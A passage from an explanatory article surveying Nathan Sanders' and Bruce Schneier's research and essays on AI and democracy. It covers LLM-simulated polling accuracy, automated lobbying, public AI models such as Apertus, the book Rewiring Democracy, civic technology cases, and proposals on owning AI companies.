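The first method can make a group's answers too uniform. If 60% of a group support a policy, "support" is the most likely answer for any one member, so a model that always picks the most likely answer will produce 20 supporters out of 20. Critics had often made this complaint about simulated answers. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which the averages were close to real ones but the variation was not, and a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found too little diversity within groups.

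To score the methods, Gong and colleagues used the earth mover's distance. One can picture each set of answers as piles of earth and measure how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one set into the other. Here is an invented example for a question with four answers, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support":

| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Support | Strongly support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
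| Human answers | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Simulated individuals | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Estimated percentages | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

To match the human answers, the simulated individuals need 30% of their answers moved one step, 20% moved two steps and 10% moved three:

0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.0.

For the estimated percentages, only 10% has to move three steps, a distance of 0.3. Dividing each distance by the number of possible answers, as the 2023 paper did, gives scores of 0.25 and 0.075, where lower is better.

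Asking for percentages came closer to the human answers in 1,299 of the 1,680 cases, or 77.3%. Its average distance from those answers was about 0.09, which was 0.107 lower than the other method's, so it cut the error by roughly half. It also estimated the group's average opinion more accurately in 72.7% of cases.

The two methods differed even more in how well they matched the spread of real answers. The standard deviation of the simulated individuals' answers was 0.423 too low on average, mainly because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. With the percentage method, it was only 0.042 too high. Simulating individuals was more accurate in some cases where the real group was nearly unanimous, because the percentage method tended to overestimate disagreement.

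This is good evidence that asking for percentages works better, at least with this model. It also fits a 2025 finding by Meister and colleagues, cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), that LLMs describe a group's answers better than they simulate them. However, Gong and colleagues did not test different values of temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. A higher temperature might have made the simulated individuals less uniform, though not necessarily more accurate.

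The percentage method also gives up the simulated person, who can answer follow-up questions or react to a campaign message, as Gong and colleagues acknowledged. Separate percentages for two questions don't show whether the people who favour tax cuts also oppose school spending. Sanders and colleagues didn't test such connections in 2023, and later results suggest that simulated individuals don't reliably reproduce them either. In a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues, cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, neither persona prompts nor further training reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey.

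### Knowing when the model is wrong

The plan to combine AI with human surveys depends on knowing when to distrust the AI. Gong and colleagues therefore converted the wording of each question into 100 numbers representing its meaning, then fitted a regression that predicts the size of the model's error from those numbers and the group. On questions not used to fit it, the regression explained 53% of the variation in the distance score and 69% of the variation in the error in spread. The same approach could not predict errors for simulated individuals at all.

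A pollster could use these predictions to decide which questions to put to real people. But the regression explained only 27% of the variation in the error in average opinion, and average opinion is often what a campaign most wants to know. The regression would also be of little help in another case like Ukraine. It uses only the question and the group, so its prediction wouldn't change if events changed people's minds but the question was worded the same way. Pollsters would still need regular human surveys to notice that opinion had shifted.

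Critics also often say that LLMs misrepresent minorities. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites research that found LLMs' answers skewed towards Western, English-speaking and urban populations. Gong and colleagues found no significant difference in the distance score by race or gender after adjusting for which question was asked. The model was worst at estimating the average opinions of conservatives, especially the very conservative.

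The result on race is only weakly reassuring, because the study put everyone who was not white into one category. A model could be wrong about Black and Asian Americans in opposite directions and still do well on the two combined. The team said they had used broad groups to get enough human answers for comparison, and called for narrower groups in future work. They also left out age, which had caused some of the clearest failures in 2023.

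GPT-4o-mini may also have been trained on the survey's results, since its training data ran to October 2023, seven months after the first release of the 2022 CES. Gong and colleagues thought it unlikely that the data included results for their particular groups, but they couldn't rule out that it contained summaries of the survey. Any such leakage might favour the percentage method, since polls usually appear in print as percentages.

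*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues in which simulated results came within about 4 percentage points on a frequently polled question, but were off by 9.8 to 18.2 points on new questions about immigration. This is consistent with LLMs partly repeating published polls, although new questions may be harder for other reasons. Gong and colleagues planned to repeat their study with the 2024 CES, which would be a cleaner test of GPT-4o-mini, particularly on questions that were not in earlier surveys.

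They tested only one model, already old when the paper appeared in March 2026, because, they explained, they had limited resources and preferred to cover more questions and groups. Current models may well do better, so the exact error rates are a poor guide to what a pollster could achieve today. A better model would still have to outperform cheaper methods. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites a 2026 study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical technique for generating artificial survey data without an LLM, matched the best LLM respondents.

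## Essays, Rewiring Democracy and present roles, 2023 to 2026

### Automated lobbying

In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Sanders and Schneier brought their idea of AI hacking to a general audience in the *New York Times*. In *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, they argued that AI threatened to replace people in lobbying.

Automated messages to government were already common. At least a million had reached the Federal Communications Commission during a dispute over internet rules five years earlier. But those campaigns relied on volume, and platforms were getting better at removing fake accounts. Sanders and Schneier worried more about combining a language model that could write the messages with a system that chose whom to send them to. The combination might find a member of Congress who had influence with party leaders but attracted few lobbyists. It could then identify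 the group whose support that member most needed, and perhaps how large a donation would win the group over. Human lobbyists do this too, but they need decades of experience and tend to work in a single state, while an AI system could try it in every legislature at once.

The two thought such software might help people who couldn't afford a lobbyist but would help the rich most, since lobbying also takes money and personal access. ChatGPT could already write the letters, but the targeting system was still hypothetical. They were more confident about it in the essay, where they called the training data "so widely available", than in their 2021 paper, where they had warned of a shortage.

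The *Times* soon published an AI-written letter in reply that opposed regulating the technology. Sanders and Schneier answered with *We Don't Need to Reinvent Our Democracy to Save It from AI*. They argued against relying on software that detects AI-written text, because it was inaccurate and could shut out people who use AI to express their own views. They also argued that slowing down lawmaking would do nothing to weaken those already powerful. They recommended limits on campaign contributions and fuller disclosure of lobbying, because AI lobbyists would work for whoever paid them. Above all, they wanted to make it easier for people to take part, for example through paid leave to testify and childcare at public meetings.

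### Public AI and the states

Sanders and Schneier also argued in *Foreign Policy* in June 2023 for public AI, meaning AI systems built or run under public control as a counterweight to those of private companies. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), they conceded that the US government was not "a perfect beacon of transparency", but thought it riskier to leave AI entirely to Silicon Valley. They wrote about public AI again in a March 2024 Brookings essay with Norman Eisen, a lawyer and former ambassador.

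*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) compared a public AI model to a public option in health care, a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. If the public model is good enough, private companies have to match its standards or lose customers.

In an April 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, Sanders and Alexander Pascal, Berkman Klein's executive director, argued that US states were the best places to try this. That June they urged Massachusetts to resist a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation. According to the Berkman Klein Center, they warned that the moratorium would paralyse innovation in responsible governance. In another article that December, Sanders and Schneier rejected the main argument for a moratorium, that a patchwork of state laws would kill innovation. A ban on state regulation wouldn't necessarily stop a state from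 building its own model, so the case against the moratorium depends on whether the states' rules are worth having.

The two also revised their view of AI's effect on elections. In September 2024 they published an *Atlantic* essay titled "AI Could Still Wreck the Presidential Election". By December, in The Conversation, they had concluded that AI had done less harm in that year's elections than some had feared, and that people had used it for more than deepfakes. They were judging visible harm, and targeted lobbying of the kind they described in 2023 would be much harder to see.

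### Rewiring Democracy

MIT Press published *Rewiring Democracy* on October 21, 2025. Its central claim, as summarised in *How AI Could Save Democracy Instead of Destroying It*, is that AI amplifies power, so what matters is whose power it amplifies. According to *Rewiring Democracy Offers a Nuanced Examination of AI's Impact*, the book treats democracy as an information system that turns what voters want into laws and policies. Because AI processes information, it could affect every stage of that system.

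*Rewiring Democracy* covers five groups: politicians, legislators, administrators, courts and citizens. Cheap AI tools could help first-time candidates run for office. Officials could use AI to enforce rules against companies that are used to evading them, and lawyers and judges could use it to get through cases faster. Citizens could use AI to organise and find points of agreement. In each case, the same tools could also help people who already hold power.

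Sanders and Schneier (2025) pointed out in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that a legislature doesn't have to change its procedures for AI to draft legislation. A single member or assistant can use AI to draft a bill, and a Brazilian municipality has already passed a law written by AI.

A legislature that wants to limit factory pollution can tell an agency to set safe limits, or it can write a limit for each chemical and type of factory into the law. Writing detailed limits takes expertise and staff time that legislators often lack, so they leave many decisions to the agency. If AI makes detailed drafting easier, legislators can keep more of those decisions. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Schneier and Sanders expect this to shift power from the executive to the legislature. Schneier added in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026) that AI could make legislators less dependent on lobbyists.

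The shift is plausible, but it may not produce better laws. AI can draft a limit for a chemical without anyone knowing whether the limit is right. An agency may also revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law. And detailed laws give lobbyists, who can also use AI, more clauses to influence. When the United Arab Emirates announced plans in 2025 to use AI to draft laws, Sanders and Schneier wrote that this wasn't necessarily a terrible idea but that governments should disclose it.

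The book proposes regulating AI development, resisting harmful uses, experimenting responsibly with helpful ones and updating democratic institutions. It also sets out seven principles for AI that helps democracy. *Review of Rewiring Democracy* mentions two of them, that AI tools should be widely available and that developers should be transparent.

### Reviews and more pessimistic scholars

*Review of Rewiring Democracy* called the book "valuable, wise, and balanced", and noted its warning that security was a neglected barrier to using AI in democracy. *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (2025) welcomed the book's "middle path" between enthusiasm and alarm, but complained that it shrank and distorted political problems to fit AI as the single solution. *Rewiring Democracy (But Not Too Much)* (2025) praised the many examples but called the book "a missed opportunity" because it ignored larger ways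 in which AI might affect democracy. A comparative review, also titled *Rewiring Democracy*, said the book's authors understood the technology unusually well but drew less on political theory and history than Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology.

*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025) treats it as telling that two AI optimists assured readers they had written every word of their book themselves. This is weak evidence against the book's argument. Readers may want an author's own words and still be content for a clerk to summarise testimony with AI, and the two authors had asked lawmakers for the same kind of disclosure.

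Some political scientists expect more harm. In *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner of Cornell University adopted the phrase "hijack democracy". They argued that if anyone can generate thousands of convincing letters, legislators can no longer use letters and emails to judge which issues their constituents feel strongly about, and that voters who can't tell what is real may stop believing anything. The safeguards they discussed included software that identifies AI-generated text, which Sanders and Schneier had said would fail.

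Sanders and Schneier thought it shouldn't matter whether a person used AI to help write a message, as long as it expressed that person's view. This is fair to the writer, but a legislator with 5,000 emails still has to work out how many people sent them. Sanders and Schneier proposed penalties for impersonating constituents and more personal contact between voters and representatives. These measures would help only in part. In February 2026 they described the contest between AI text and detection software as a no-win arms race.

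In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), David Altman of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile wrote about referendums that citizens can start themselves. He imagined a European country in 2029 where an AI system finds public anger over immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportations and organises the signatures within days. Fake personas then flood the campaign, and the measure passes with 58% of the vote. His evidence that AI has already caused electoral shocks is thin. He cited a fake recording in Slovakia that only "potentially" swayed the vote, and the Brexit referendum of 2016, which predates today's generative AI. But he identified a real difficulty with using AI to make participation easier, because the delay and effort of a petition also give people time to deliberate. One of his remedies was AI platforms run in the public interest, which is close to what Sanders and Schneier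 want.

In November 2025, after an audience at the World Forum on Democracy in Strasbourg had seemed to expect the worst from AI, Schneier and Sanders (2025) published a general reply to the pessimists, *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide*. They accepted that AI could spread distrust and help authoritarian leaders, but gave four examples of people using it to improve democracy. Such examples prove that the benefits are possible, but can't establish that they are larger than the harms.

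### Japan, Switzerland, Brazil and Scotland

In 2026 the two looked more closely at such cases in a series for The Renovator. The first article, *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), is about Takahiro Anno, a software engineer who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. An AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream. Anno came fifth of 56 candidates, then won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in 2025 with a new party, Team Mirai. The party won 11 seats in the lower house in early 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026).

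Team Mirai lets people propose changes to its manifesto by talking to a chatbot, which writes up and submits each proposal. One version of the manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348, including 190 made through the chatbot. It accepted about 2% of the suggestions made through the chatbot, but probably more than half of the 200 or so that people submitted directly, some of which may have been technical corrections that are easy to accept. The chatbot greatly increased the number of ideas that reached the party, but most of them changed nothing. Anno makes the final decisions. He told Schneier and Sanders that the people who use these tools may not be typical, so he uses the tools to discover a range of views and doesn't count the responses as votes.

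The most useful test of public AI in these essays is Apertus, an LLM that researchers at Swiss public universities released in September 2025. In *Switzerland Shows Us an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) reported that it has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that its makers trained it with hydropower on a public supercomputer. The makers also removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training. The final training run took 6 million hours of processor time, and the whole project took perhaps 10 million. At commercial rates of $6 to $10 an hour, that time would cost between $36 million and $100 million.

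So a small country can afford a public model, but Apertus was well behind the leaders. It scored 69.6% on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored over 92%. Sanders and Schneier compared it with the model behind the original ChatGPT. They also suggested that users might prefer its answers to GPT-5's a third of the time, because people prefer a model with a 20% higher score only 67% of the time. That estimate is optimistic, because GPT-5's score is about 32% higher and a figure for models in general may not hold for these two.

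Democratic control was also limited. The team wrote a charter of eleven principles for the model's behaviour and surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, whose average agreement was 97%. But the researchers didn't want politicians involved in their decisions, and Sanders and Schneier acknowledged that Apertus had less public oversight than a water company might. It was also uncertain whether Apertus would compete for customers. Swissinfo noted that UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, was already working with OpenAI and Microsoft. Apertus has since become the basis of Alpha Chat, a chatbot from the organisation Current AI, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*.

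Civic technology projects in Brazil proved hard to sustain. Volunteers built Rosie, a bot that searched politicians' expense claims for oddities, such as a $2,000 lunch, and posted them on Twitter after a human check. Some politicians returned money, but the authorities brought no prosecutions, and the code has had no substantial update in about six years. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI & the Struggle for Open Knowledge in Brazil*, called much of civic technology "a graveyard". Open Knowledge Brasil, which took over Rosie, had shrunk from 15 staff to eight, all part-time. Its main current project collects the official gazettes of 469 municipalities into one searchable database. The organization's director hoped that AI coding tools would let fewer people maintain the database, though they wouldn't replace the lost funding.

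The Scottish article is about Comhairle, a government-funded platform for public consultations. Its founder, Stuart Lynn, is another astrophysicist who moved into civic technology. He had worked on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify galaxies. A Comhairle chatbot interviews participants and turns their answers into short statements, which they can correct before anyone else sees them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) reported in *Citizen Science Leads to Civic AI in Scotland* that more than 1,000 residents took part in a consultation on housing in South Staffordshire, England, but they did not say whether it changed the council's plan. *Essays Tagged "Renovator"* (2026) lists a fifth article, from September, on using AI to help write a constitution for the US Virgin Islands.

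### Who should own the AI companies

By then the two were also writing regularly for the *Guardian*, where they applied their views on ownership to the largest AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and put it in a public wealth fund. The public would share the profits and gain votes on the companies' boards.

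In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) supported both goals and did "not outright oppose" the fund. But they argued that a government owning half of these companies would want their value to rise, and might therefore weaken regulation or suppress competition. They pointed to Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies and, in their view, has not pushed them towards greener policies. They preferred to pursue the goals separately, with a tax to share the wealth and a public AI option to influence how companies behave. The tax could apply to data centres' energy use or to tokens, the small units of text that AI models process.

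But taxes can create a similar conflict of interest, because a government that relies on a token tax collects more money as people use more AI. Norway also taxes its oil producers heavily, so share ownership alone can't explain its dependence on oil. An energy tax at least gives companies a reason to use less energy.

In August, Schneier and Sanders went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), proposing nationalisation only if the companies "should fail in the financial markets". They thought this could happen because new models are expensive and lose their value within months, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. They said they didn't know when it might happen.

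The government would then split each company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would become regulated utilities under local or regional ownership. The public models would carry no paid promotion and train only on licensed data. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and staff pay would follow civil service scales.

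This is compatible with the June column, since an agency would have no share price to protect. But pay is a weak point. Schneier and Sanders wanted to save the companies largely for their talented staff, yet they invited anyone unhappy with a government salary to leave, and Google could presumably still afford to hire those who did.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had already objected to the senator's plan, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and that people should fear a central government AI (Fortune, 2026). Readers of Schneier's blog made a similar point about the August column, and one said that private buyers would buy what was left anyway. The fear of government control is the more serious objection. Schneier and Sanders relied on democratic oversight to keep the laboratories honest, yet in 2025 had themselves warned about the Trump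 administration's plans to replace civil servants with AI.

### Campaign spending

In September 2026, Schneier and Sanders (2026) published *How American Political Campaigns Are Using AI*. They searched federal spending disclosures back to 2020 and found that 523 candidates and campaigns had paid AI vendors at least $17 million. In four states, they found at least $92,000 in such payments since 2022, with about ten times as much in 2026 so far as in all of 2024.

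The federal total is a poor guide to spending on chatbots. More than a quarter of it, $4.7 million, went to a single automated texting company in the 2022 election cycle. At least 80 federal campaigns and committees had paid OpenAI a total of only about $50,000. Anthropic went from almost no political customers to at least 65 in 2026, with nearly two Democrats for every Republican. Spending is also a poor measure of use, because a campaign may use a cheap subscription to help write every speech.

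Only six federal campaigns or committees reported paying ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and they spent about $1,400. Yet the Wesleyan Media Project counted at least 164 political advertisements with AI-generated media. At least $80 million was spent on these advertisements, mostly on showing them rather than on AI. Schneier and Sanders attributed the gap to consultants and media firms, which don't have to itemise what they buy. They suspected that most campaign use of AI happened through these firms, but the disclosures can't confirm it.

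### Catastrophic risk

Sanders's fullest statement on catastrophic risk is *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions*, written with Schneier in 2023. In it, they called people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity "doomsayers", and counted the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them. Sanders and Schneier didn't dismiss the danger "out of hand", but they called the emphasis on it a misguided bet and sided with those who worried about present harms, such as biased policing. They cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought any existential danger would develop slowly enough for people to change course.

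Much of the essay is about the motives of the people involved, including billionaires with an interest in the far future. We can't tell from those motives whether Hinton and Bengio are right, and the essay includes no evidence for Brooks's forecast.

Sanders and Schneier kept the same priorities in their 2026 columns. In June they called the concentration of power and wealth among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk from AI, and in August they described replacing humans with artificial general intelligence as a "fanciful" goal. That description already looked dated. In September Schneier reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, asked only to see whether it could break any of a set of unsolved Enigma messages, had chosen one, written the necessary software and deciphered the message. Codebreaking is only one skill, but the model had worked independently on a problem that people had left unsolved.

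### Posts in December 2026

Sanders is an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, which used the title "Faculty Associate" in June 2025 but "affiliate" in its 2026 notices. According to the center's biography, Sanders has helped build and lead data science teams at Harvard Business Publishing, but no dates are given, so this may be a current or past job. An undated biography at LLRX lists Sanders as a board member of the American Institute of Physics and an associate editor of the *Harvard Data Science Review*, and these positions may also be current or past.
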